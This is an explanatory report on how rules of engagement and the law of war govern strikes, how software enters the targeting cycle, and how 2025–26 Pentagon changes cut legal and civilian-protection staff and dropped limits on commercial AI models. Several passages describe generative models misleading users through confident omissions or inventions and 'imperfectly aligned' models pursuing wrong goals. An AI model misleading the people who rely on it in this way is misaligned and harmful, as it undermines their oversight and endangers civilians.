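# Rules of engagement, the law of war and military AI: does removing guardrails make generative models more dangerous?

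## How rules of engagement and the law of war govern a strike

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military's own command that set out when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force. They must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which binds all sides in an armed conflict and which soldiers more often call the law of war or the law of armed conflict. Both ROE and IHL apply to strikes that staff plan with the help of artificial intelligence. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that IHL applies when militaries use AI. Its resolution covers every stage of a military AI system's life, as the international lawyer Khachatryan notes in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*.

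Since 2025, US defence leaders have rejected some of these limits, along with restrictions that AI companies build into their commercial models. Critics say this makes generative models more dangerous in war. Generative models are AI models, such as large language models, that produce text, images or plans in response to a request. Judging this dispute requires knowing who applies each limit in a single strike, when they apply it, and which mistakes it can stop.

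### The law that binds every side

Most of the relevant law is in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), a treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Three of its duties matter for targeting.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 states the general rule, article 51 applies it to people and article 52 applies it to objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object must pass a two-part test before it can be attacked. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can pass the test while supply convoys cross it and fail after they stop. A school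 normally fails but can pass if fighters store weapons in it.

Proportionality, in articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Because the comparison depends on what was expected at the time of the decision, a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation, and a reckless attack can still be a violation even if, by luck, it harms few civilians.

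The third duty, precautions, takes up most of article 57. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. How much this requires depends on what counts as "feasible". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US instruction that the Pentagon has since revised, defines it as what is practicable given the information reasonably available at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. Quéguiner, writing in the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that the duties are still clear standards of conduct, and that their wording is flexible only because misjudgements will happen.

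The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty's rules bind American forces only where they restate customary law, which is general state practice that states accept as legally required. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, the United States regards article 57, and article 58 on the defender's precautions, as customary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also treat the core of articles 48, 51 and 52 as binding law. In their instructions, they state that the law of war requires forces to take feasible precautions to target only military objects and prohibits excessive civilian harm.

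The disagreements are marginal. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, the United States accepted a duty to minimise collateral damage but insisted that this duty derives from proportionality, not distinction. American doctrine also counts more objects as military, since the Joint Chiefs include whatever supports an enemy's "war-sustaining capability" as well as its fighting.

A third difference, which may be the most important for strikes planned with software, concerns doubt. Articles 50 and 52 require attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person, or an object such as a house or school, is civilian. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. The manual's drafters worried that a presumption would tempt defenders to mix fighters with civilians.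 In 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to require commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives, according to the text quoted in a companion Lieber Institute article of the same name. The Pentagon also added a section on verifying targets, while affirming that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment.

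### What rules of engagement add

IHL sets minimum limits on the use of force, and a government may want much stricter ones for its own forces. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, describes ROE as a mixture of law, national policy and the needs of the mission. Policy might rule out a lawful target because striking it would turn world opinion against the attacker or widen the war. Mission needs might limit a unit on a training deployment to using force in self-defence.

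ROE can be stricter than the law but never looser. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified model for any country's use, gives examples of stricter rules. A commander may prohibit attacks in which any collateral damage is foreseeable, or attacks likely to injure children, or may order forces to disable a target instead of destroying it. A government can therefore loosen its ROE considerably without changing the law, by allowing strikes that the law already permitted but its policy had barred. Doing so removes a margin for error. A rule against any foreseeable civilian death stops such a strike before a planner has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is "excessive", so a mistake in that judgment kills nobody.

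American ROE start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the secretary of defense approves and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues. The current version dates from 2005 and much of it is secret, so public debate relies largely on extracts. A regional headquarters such as Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, adds rules for its theatre. A task force under it adds more, as do the levels below. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer quoted in Just Security, counted as many as nine levels of added rules below the standing rules.

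In the army chapter's example of one such step, a task force commander receives theatre rules that do not restrict artillery fire at unobserved targets, adds a restriction, and sends the tightened rules to the force. Subordinate commanders may tighten rules in this way, though the secretary of defense must be told. They may not authorise anything a superior has prohibited. Each soldier gets a pocket card that sets out key points, such as which forces count as hostile, in short, direct sentences. Soldiers don't consult the card in a firefight, so units drill its contents beforehand.

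Systems of ROE differ on whether commanders may take an action the rules do not mention. Cole and colleagues draft on the assumption that such an action is forbidden, except in self-defence. The American standing rules, by contrast, allow commanders in the field to use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved it for higher approval. By that logic, if the ROE do not mention a new piece of software, a commander may use it within the law.

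Several terms recur in these documents:

- A declared hostile force is a group that the proper authority has named as an enemy. Troops may attack its members for what they are, without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness.
- Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. It triggers the right of self-defence, as an actual attack does. Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention, with signs such as aiming a weapon or closing to firing range. In the American definition "imminent" does not have to mean immediate.
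- Positive identification is a characterisation of the person or object that is accurate enough to support a decision to attack.
- A no-strike list records places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and refugee camps.
- A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, before the strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects nearby.
- The approval level is the rank or office that must consent. Cole and colleagues speak of "retained" rules, which lie dormant until a named commander activates them.

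*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), written after the US defence secretary attacked such rules at a briefing, describes ROE as a practical way of translating the law for use in split-second decisions. Carswell cautions that treaty and customary law do not translate easily into ROE, a difficulty that exists between lawyers and soldiers even when no computer is involved.

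### Where software enters the targeting cycle

Armed forces follow a process to get from a rule to a strike. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, sets out the six phases that US and NATO doctrine share. The table lists the work that software can do in each phase.

| Phase | What people do | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets aims and limits | A generative model summarises background reports |
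| 2. Target development | Staff find, vet, validate and rank targets | A classifier flags objects in imagery; a generative model drafts the target file |
| 3. Capabilities | Planners match weapons to desired effects | Software models blast effects and compares options |
| 4. Decision | The commander decides and assigns forces | A decision-support system ranks plans |
| 5. Execution | Units plan the mission and carry it out | Software tracks the target; an autonomous weapon may select and attack it |
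| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the result and the next step | A classifier compares images; a generative model drafts the report |

When the target is known in advance, staff may have days for these phases. In dynamic targeting, the doctrinal term for striking targets of opportunity, they may have to complete every check in minutes.

The table contains two kinds of system that people often conflate in public debate. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for people who then decide. Khachatryan gives the example of Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli analysts relied on in 2024 to generate target lists. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and the Pentagon has a separate policy for such weapons, Directive 3000.09. The legal distinction is clear enough, but the difference can shrink in practice because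 a person who approves a recommendation every few seconds contributes little to the decision.

Generative models also differ from older image classifiers, whose errors are easier to measure. A classifier assigns labels from a fixed list. Project Maven, one of Vestner's examples, applied computer vision to video to detect, classify and track objects. The output is a box around a vehicle, a label and a score, and testers can measure the error rate by running the software on images whose contents they already know. A generative model writes free text. When asked about a building, it may produce three paragraphs that combine an old database entry, an intercepted call and a guess in the same confident tone. Its errors include omissions and inventions, they vary with the wording of the request, and no single error rate captures them. One product can contain both kinds of software. Palantir built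 the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is now the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence and managing targets.

### How an order for people becomes a limit on a machine

ROE are written for people. A soldier told that a target needs visual identification knows roughly what to do, but software needs a value it can test. Engineers can supply such a value for some rules. They can load the no-strike list as outlines on a map and block any aim point inside one. They can also limit a system to a set area and number of hours, or have it discard imagery older than a set date.

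Some ROE are already close to code. In the model rules of Cole and colleagues, one template requires identification by a chosen number or combination of means, such as thermal imaging, radio intercepts or an object's track. Another prohibits using information from a specified source to identify targets. A drafter who distrusted a particular AI product could name it as the prohibited source.

Confidence thresholds are a common coded limit and are easy to misread. Suppose a system passes on only nominations that score 95 per cent or more. If the scores are well calibrated, nominations at exactly 95 per cent are right 95 times in 100, so 1,000 of them will include about 50 errors. The scores may no longer be well calibrated if the buildings differ from those in the training data. A threshold limits how many doubtful cases reach a person, but it cannot show which of the remaining cases are wrong.

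Other rules are built into the system only as steps that a person must complete before the process continues, such as a lawyer's review or a commander's approval. Khachatryan would match these steps to the stakes, with tight limits of place and time for pre-authorised defensive systems, explicit human approval even when time is short, and full deliberation for the gravest strikes. When the situation is uncertain, the system should revert to surveillance only. How well a required step works depends on how carefully the person does it, and people tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias).

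Afina (2024) argues in *Combat Code Compliance* that work on legal compliance should start earlier, with the data and the design. If developers lack direct evidence of military use and train a model on proxies for it, the error those proxies introduce is present before any commander sees a nominated target.

Some legal judgements are extremely hard to put into software, and the hardest is whether the expected civilian deaths would be "excessive" compared with the military value of a strike. A computer can estimate deaths, and perhaps the military value of a radio mast, but the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Vestner describes much of targeting law as open-textured and dependent on context, with the judgement of a "reasonable commander" as its standard. To code that standard, someone has to turn a qualitative judgement into a number in advance, for situations that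 nobody has yet seen. The same problem arises in deciding whether a man carrying boxes is taking a direct part in the fighting, or whether another hour of surveillance is feasible.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that article 57 requires an analysis but not a human analyst, so a machine that did the analysis well enough would comply. Vestner expects the law itself to change as armed forces define vague terms more precisely to set parameters for their systems. That could make decisions more consistent, but whoever sets the parameters would decide once, for thousands of strikes, what commanders used to decide case by case.

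### Three kinds of guardrail

"Guardrail" covers very different things in this debate, so this report uses separate names for three of them. Rules on force are international humanitarian law (IHL) and rules of engagement (ROE). Institutional checks are the people and offices that apply those rules or examine the tools: military lawyers, civilian-protection staff, testing offices and investigators. Model safeguards are limits on the AI itself, namely safety training, refusals (when a model declines a request) and the supplier's restrictions on use.

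The rules governing a strike, the staff who apply them and the safeguards built into AI models depend on one another. A rule can remain in force on paper after the staff who applied it have gone. Model safeguards matter chiefly for generative models, since an image classifier has no requests to refuse. These safeguards operate without information about a particular operation's rules of engagement unless someone supplies it.

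### One building, followed through the checks

Suppose that an image classifier flags a two-storey building at the edge of a town. A generative model writes a file listing it as a probable ammunition depot, with 94 per cent confidence, consistent with an earlier database record. The record was once correct, but the army left the building two years ago and it now houses a clinic. The checks on this invented case follow the order of the model targeting checklist of Cole and colleagues, with details from the American instruction of 2015.

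A safeguard in the model could act first. A well-trained model might add a note that the database record is old and that no recent source confirms it. It might equally omit the note, and the file would then read as though two sources agree when there is only one recent observation.

Staff next check whether the ROE give them authority to strike. The building lies inside the permitted area, and the enemy army is a declared hostile force. This check would rule out a target across a border, but it does not rule out the clinic.

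The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require forces to check every target against the latest no-strike list before attacking, and medical facilities have their own category code. Software can run the comparison instantly. If an aid agency has reported the clinic and an analyst has entered it with an accurate outline, the strike stops here, and normally only the regional commander or a designated representative could change the building's status. There are exceptions for urgent strikes on places in confirmed military use and for troops under fire. If nobody has entered the clinic, the comparison returns no match, which a hurried reader may mistake for evidence that the building is military.

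Positive identification is the step most likely to catch the error. An analyst who studies new images may notice an ambulance, or patients queuing in the morning. A rule that requires two means of identification helps only if the two are independent. The model's summary and the old record are not independent, because the summary draws on the record.

A military lawyer can reach the same point through article 52 by asking what the building contributes to the fighting today and what its destruction would change. The lawyer can't answer either question just from the fact that the building was once a depot. If doubt persists, the building should be presumed civilian and not attacked.

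Suppose it does not, and the file moves on to the collateral damage estimate. Under the 2015 instruction, commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. With fresh images, someone can look at the site again. The casualty estimate relies on tables of population density and weapon effects. In simplified form, it multiplies the floor area within reach of the weapon by the number of people per unit of area, then by the share of those people whom the weapon would probably kill or injure (the casualty factor). If 1,000 square metres of neighbouring flats lie within reach and the casualty factor is 0.3, the estimate is nine at night, when 30 people are home, and three by day, when ten are.

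An analyst who accepts the label "depot" counts the neighbours but not the patients inside the target. Under the instruction, positive identification is not primarily this analyst's job. The analyst can therefore calculate the estimate carefully and correctly without catching the most important mistake, the wrong label.

The low casualty estimate also affects who approves the strike. In the 2015 system, an estimate above a fixed cutoff made a target "sensitive" and could send the decision up to the secretary of defense or the president. The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such a figure had at least forced a conversation about acceptable casualties. Commanders tend to refer strikes that look dangerous to civilians to their superiors, with or without a cutoff. A strike on the mislabelled clinic looks safe,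 so a more junior officer approves it after fewer people have examined it.

The remaining questions on the checklist concern ways to do less harm: whether another target offers the same advantage at less risk, whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would work, and whether the attacker can give a warning. Planners who believe the building is a depot may choose the hours when the fewest neighbours are at home. If those hours fall at night, when the clinic is closed, this could save lives by accident. A warning could help more, since the staff might telephone someone to say that the building is a clinic.

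Proportionality comes last and addresses a different error. Suppose instead that the depot is real and the clinic stands next door. Identification succeeds, the estimate includes the patients, and the commander has to decide whether destroying the ammunition justifies the expected deaths. One commander might decide that it does if the shells would reach the front that night, but no reasonable commander should if they are obsolete. Software can supply the estimate and the inventory, but Vestner's open-textured standard leaves the weighing to judgement.

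The final line of the checklist permits the attack but requires continued monitoring and a new assessment if circumstances change, so a drone operator who sees a stretcher at the door must stop the attack. Operators can stop an autonomous weapon that is already on its way only if its designers built in a means of recall.

After the strike, those who assess and investigate it can find out what the building was. This is too late to help the people in the clinic, but officials can still use the findings to correct the record, remove the same outdated entry from other target files and show the testing office what the classifier got wrong. They can do this only if the investigators are still in their posts and someone reads their reports.

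## The argument, and the record of what was rejected

The critics' argument has three links:

1. Looser rules on force raise civilian harm.
2. Generative models with fewer safeguards behave worse.
3. The two compound, because the checks that officials removed would have caught the models' errors.

Different people make different parts of the argument. In a statement of 2 March 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) accused the Pentagon of having "deliberately and systematically weakened" the protections that keep US forces within the law of war. It pointed to remarks about rules of engagement, the removal of senior military lawyers and the loss of civilian-protection teams, but did not mention AI. It said it would still assess whether these steps unlawfully increased the risk to civilians. Wes Bryant, a former air force targeting specialist whom the Pentagon forced out of its civilian-protection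 centre in 2025, told ProPublica that "everything else starts slipping" once a military tolerates more civilian deaths.

Other writers make the complaint about AI. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), for instance, criticises the Pentagon for leaving ethics out of its plans for AI models. None of these writers states the third link explicitly, although only that link makes the loss of lawyers and analysts a problem for AI in particular.

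"More dangerous" can also mean two things here. A critic may mean that the model itself is worse, because the Pentagon has bought a version with less safety training or fewer refusals. Or the critic may mean that the model is unchanged, but fewer people and rules now limit whether its answer leads to a bombing. An order to soldiers does not change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the range of answers it gives to a request. The two meanings overlap if staff paste the ROE into a model's instructions, because looser rules can then change what it recommends.

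A hypothetical example shows how the two combine. Suppose that a model wrongly labels 20 buildings in every 1,000 as military, and that reviewers catch three-quarters of those errors. The force then strikes five wrong buildings. If the command cuts its reviewers and those who remain catch only a quarter of the errors, it strikes 15 with the same model. If it keeps the reviewers but adopts a model that mislabels 40 buildings, it strikes ten. If it does both, it strikes 30. The model's errors have doubled and the share that slips through has tripled, so wrong strikes have risen sixfold. The third link in the argument is that the two effects multiply in this way. That depends on the reviewers having caught many errors to begin with, since removing people who approved everything would change nothing.

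### Rules on force: what Hegseth said, and which orders changed

On 30 September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the country's generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that US forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". He promised "common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters" instead, and gave no example of a stupid rule. The quotations are from the transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Addresses General and Flag Officers at Quantico* (2025), published by the Department of War, a secondary name that the Department of Defense adopted that month.

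Hegseth announced ten directives in the same speech. Those he described concern physical standards, shaving, the handling of complaints, personnel records and mandatory training, not ROE. He discussed ROE near the end of the speech and attached no order to it.

Some of the directives could still affect the use of force indirectly. Hegseth cut mandatory training without saying whether classes on the law of war would go. He also changed the rules on personnel records so that "earnest" or minor mistakes would not follow an officer for a whole career. As far as the speech shows, he did not have wrongful strikes in mind. He complained more generally that fear of mistakes makes officers timid, but that fear may also lead them to check a target twice.

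Hegseth returned to the subject on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States began its air campaign against Iran. He said in the Department of War briefing *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* that American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". In military usage an authority is a permission to act, so "maximum authorities" may mean that commanders had pushed decisions down to lower ranks. A milder reading is that he was mostly promising a war with limited goals. He went straight on to reject nation-building, and the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* quotes him giving the destruction of Iran's missiles and navy as war aims.

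Neither set of remarks shows that anyone rewrote an order. The standing rules still date from 2005, and commands keep the rules for a current campaign secret, so outsiders can't compare the ROE for Iran with earlier ones. The evidence that orders did change comes from more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who told ProPublica that President Trump and his aides had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. If they are right, the ROE changed in the strict sense. But nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and ProPublica cites no document and does not say which theatre's rules changed. It also reports that US strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. That increase is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it, because a president can order more strikes under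 the same rules.

The better-documented changes fall just outside ROE. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon rolled back its restrictions on antipersonnel landmines, went ahead with buying cluster munitions and left civilian protection out of the 2026 National Defense Strategy. The landmine decision loosened a limit on force, but that limit governs the use of a weapon, not whom a targeting cell may attack.

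### Model safeguards: the memo of 9 January 2026

The record is much clearer for AI models because Hegseth put his instructions in writing. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo he signed on 9 January, orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and creates seven lead projects. One of them, GenAI.mil, is to give commercial AI models to some three million civilian and military staff. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Generative models are therefore meant to help with targeting as well as office work.

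The passage on safeguards appears under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term since 2021 for its approach to safe and lawful AI. It bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and separately requires it to use models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Tuning happens in training and changes how a model answers. A usage policy is a supplier's condition on what customers may do, so removing it from a contract does not change the model.

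Hegseth did not define ideological tuning. He put the ban next to a sentence rejecting diversity, equity and inclusion, so the narrow reading is that he wanted no political slant in the answers, which need not make a model more dangerous. A broader reading would also ban any reluctance that a company has trained into its model, including a habit of warning about civilians, and removing that might make the model more dangerous. He did not define objectivity either, but he gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish benchmarks for it as a primary criterion for buying models. A good benchmark could become a safeguard, since a model that invents evidence or favours one side would score badly, but a poor one could reward a model for agreeing with its buyers. Three days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks would carry Grok,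 the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Defense One describes Grok as having a partisan slant of its own.

The memo also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, the kind of demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Such a clause takes away the supplier's right to object to a lawful use. The model may still refuse as many requests as before unless the supplier also retrains it or switches off its filters, which the memo does not explicitly order.

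Other passages are relevant to how carefully the Pentagon checks a model before using it. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend, and an imperfectly aligned model might pursue the wrong goal or mislead its user. He also wanted vendors to deliver their newest models so that staff could use them within 30 days of public release, which leaves about that long for testing. In the memo, he asked for measures of speed, usage and effect on the mission but named none for errors or civilian harm, although parts of the strategy are in a classified annex.

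Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board cannot set aside an act of Congress or release the country from the law of war. But its authority does seem to cover the department's own policies, which include most of its rules on testing AI and its directive on autonomous weapons, and Hegseth named no exceptions. A list of what the board has actually waived would be better evidence of danger than its formal powers, but neither the memo nor the press coverage of it provides one.

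Defense One notes that the memo omits ethics but does not explicitly rescind the Pentagon's stated preference for meaningful human control over the use of force. Commanders might interpret the memo differently. But Hegseth told the digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, so the older documents could still be revised.

### Institutional checks: lawyers and civilian-protection staff

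About a month after taking office in early 2025, Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers, the judge advocates general. ProPublica reports that he had described military lawyers as "roadblocks". According to Human Rights Watch, he replaced the heads of the army, navy and air force legal services and publicly cited no misconduct.

The posts therefore still exist, but new people hold them. Neither organisation reports how many lawyers now review strikes or how often they object. If the dismissals have weakened legal review, they have probably done so through lower-ranking lawyers, who might hesitate to question a target after seeing their superiors lose their jobs. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

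The cuts to civilian-protection staff are easier to count. The staff worked for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, a programme the Pentagon launched in August 2022 after a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 killed an aid worker and nine relatives. Before an operation, they mapped where civilians lived and moved, and checked and updated the no-strike list. Afterwards, they assessed reports of harm and used the lessons in training. They might have put the mislabelled clinic on the no-strike list. The programme's hub was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

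Press counts of the losses differ because they cover different groups. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) relies on the Center's annual report, dated 4 April 2026, which the Pentagon had not yet released. ProPublica relies on former personnel and covers the whole programme.

| Whom the count covers | Before the cuts | Afterwards | Source |
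|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the programme, at all commands | About 200 | About 90% of the programme gone | ProPublica |
| The Center | Roughly 30 | No figure | ProPublica |
| The Center, including troops and contractors | 40 in January 2025 | Nine at the end of 2025 | The Intercept |
| Central Command's team | 10 | One, then "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran campaign | ProPublica |

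The fall from 40 to nine is a cut of 78 per cent, which does not contradict the 90 per cent figure for the whole programme. ProPublica's lower starting figure for the Center may leave out contractors, though ProPublica does not say so. The Intercept reports a reduction from ten people to one at Central Command, citing its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, but does not mention the refilled posts.

While the Center was losing people, it was building an AI tool to do some of their work. Its staff loaded civilian-harm data into AskSage, an AI platform the army already used, so that military staff could analyse the civilian environment quickly. The Intercept reports that the prototype cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent during an army exercise. The Center also used the spread of the Maven Smart System to develop a fuller picture of the civilian environment for field commands.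 A current defence official called the result a "better layer of protection".

This complicates the third link. A small team with a fast tool might examine places that a larger team never reached. But the reported gain is in speed, with no figure for accuracy, and a faster assessment doesn't help if it overlooks a clinic. The tool also leaves more of the checking to AI, so if it uses the same outdated records as the model that nominated the target, it may repeat the mistake.

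### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for the civilian-harm programme, according to an evaluation published on 13 May 2026 by its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026). The plan divided the objectives into 133 actions, with a final deadline at the end of September 2025. The inspectors asked every responsible part of the department for evidence of progress and then rated each objective.

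The Trump administration is only partly responsible for that result. The inspectors found slow civilian hiring, early tasks that ran late and delayed later ones, and a steering committee that did not assign responsible offices until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. In their first assessment, in February 2025, they still rated seven of the 11 objectives mostly complete and the rest partly complete (an appendix gives the split as six and five). By July 2025 they had changed all 11 to "at risk" because one or more parts of the department had stopped work.

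In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply shrinking the Center. The army also proposed scrapping the action plan and Instruction 3000.17, the department's written policy on civilian harm. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center, and in June it published a budget that cut the programme's money and posts. As of April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the February proposals, but officials acted as though he had. The steering committee did not meet again after December 2024, and an official at one command told the inspectors that the command had largely shed its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

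The army also stopped paying for a database that was to hold reports of civilian harm in a standard format. It was due to enter service on 1 October 2025, although user tests had found it unusable at that stage. Its loss makes the first link harder to test, because a military that doesn't collect such reports cannot show that its looser rules did no harm, and its critics also lose a source of evidence. On the day news of the evaluation broke, Admiral Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). He knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation in a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions.

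One objective in the plan, reducing the misidentification of targets and the cognitive biases behind it, bears directly on AI. The army had reopened a school for red teams, groups that challenge a plan and its assumptions. Joint Special Operations Command had built its own training on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals. The army later halted funding for red-team instructors. The DoD Inspector General also found that the Joint Staff had never standardised the level of confidence in intelligence that a commander needs before claiming positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had required only common terminology. Without a common standard, a file that gives "94 per cent confidence" may be enough for one command and too little for another. This gap predates the current leadership, so restoring the old staff would not by itself close it.

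Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, to oversee compliance with it and to operate the Center. The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the army's leadership that it was already breaking the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

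Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed. He replied in December 2025 that the department had named the senior official the law requires and that the Center still had dedicated full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and wanted the policy to reflect "current leadership's priorities". He expected to finish reviewing the Center by the end of January 2026 and the wider policy by the end of the year. The inspectors answered that naming an official is not enough to comply, because the law also lists the official's duties, and they left their recommendations open.

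Critics have also questioned the evaluation's independence. Just Security notes that Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and that the successor's earlier ties to the administration raised doubts about the office. A former chief of harm assessments at the Center, the post Bryant once held, called the evaluation a "whitewash" in The Intercept. If the office leaned towards the administration, its findings against the department deserve more weight. The evaluation's account of the delays under President Biden has separate support, since Just Security finds that many of the conclusions match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

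### Ten AI projects under audit

The inspector general looked at the people who protect civilians. The main source on the people who test and oversee AI is *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor for Congress, published on 14 October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidance on Responsible AI, which rests on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021 that cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The Pentagon expected the guidance to speed up the adoption of AI, because soldiers would trust systems that someone had checked. Hegseth's memo treats much of the same work as a source of delay.

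GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main results:

- Four of the ten officials said that their project had no requirements aligned with the tenets.
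- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.
- All ten had taken at least one step towards the tenet on governance, and nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies.

A careful team should identify risks, so the fact that six in ten did is not necessarily alarming. The four teams that found none may be more worrying, depending on what their systems do. The missing requirements matter more than these counts. If a contract does not require a system to report its uncertainty, for example, testers have no agreed standard by which to fail it.

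The sample is small and GAO warned against generalising from it. Ten projects are under 3 per cent of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was higher. Some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth signed the AI memo, so it cannot measure the memo's effect. It shows that compliance was already patchy under guidance that had never been binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo and are "not a department instruction".

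The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for the guidance, was also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials did not expect to fill the rest. A council meant to settle problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

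GAO also reports that since August 2025 the chief digital and AI office, which contains the division, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The January memo put the same under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the safeguards that the office promotes.

### The case for fewer limits

Hegseth's defence of looser rules of engagement draws on his time as an infantry officer in Iraq and Afghanistan. At Quantico he said that all he had wanted as a platoon leader was authority for the people doing the fighting. If a squad leader sees armed men setting up a mortar but has to wait for approval from a distant headquarters, the men may fire or disappear before it comes. A rule that spares civilians in one village can then get soldiers killed, and perhaps other civilians whom the mortar hits. Officers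 who expect punishment for any mistake may also avoid sound decisions that carry some risk.

ROE normally leave the right of self-defence intact, so this argument applies mainly to attacks that a force chooses to make. It is also stronger for a platoon in contact with the enemy than for planners preparing missile strikes from hundreds of miles away, who are in less danger if they take another hour. Hegseth offered no figures for troops lost to restrictive rules, but an assessment that counts only civilian deaths leaves out the risk those rules pose to troops.

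A second objection is that the civilian-harm programme duplicated existing protections. Some critics told ProPublica or argued elsewhere that the law of war and ordinary targeting procedure already protect civilians, and that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who must adapt quickly. The Joint Staff similarly told the inspectors in writing that the department "already complies with federal law" on civilian harm. On this view, the Pentagon cut bureaucracy without changing its legal duties. Hegseth's memo does not authorise unlawful strikes, and even the contested contract clause covers only lawful uses.

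The duties remain, but carrying them out requires staff. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the DoD Inspector General that eliminating the staff and funding raises the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They also said that misidentified targets hurt the military, because they waste munitions and take staff away from their normal work.

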